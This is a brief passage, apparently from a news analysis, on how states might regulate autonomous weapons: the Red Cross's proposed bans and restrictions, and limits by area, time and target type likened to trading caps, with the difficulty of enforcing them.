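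Armies make conventional targeting decisions too often to review each strike carefully, and an enemy that skips the review may fire first. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such restrictions could resemble trading caps. Officers could confine a weapon to a stretch of sea, a few hours and one type of target, such as incoming missiles, and let it react at full speed within those limits. This would suit a ship's defences better than a battle in a city, where the weapon would have to distinguish fighters from civilians. The limits would be harder to enforce than trading caps because a battlefield has no regulator to stop a side that ignores them.
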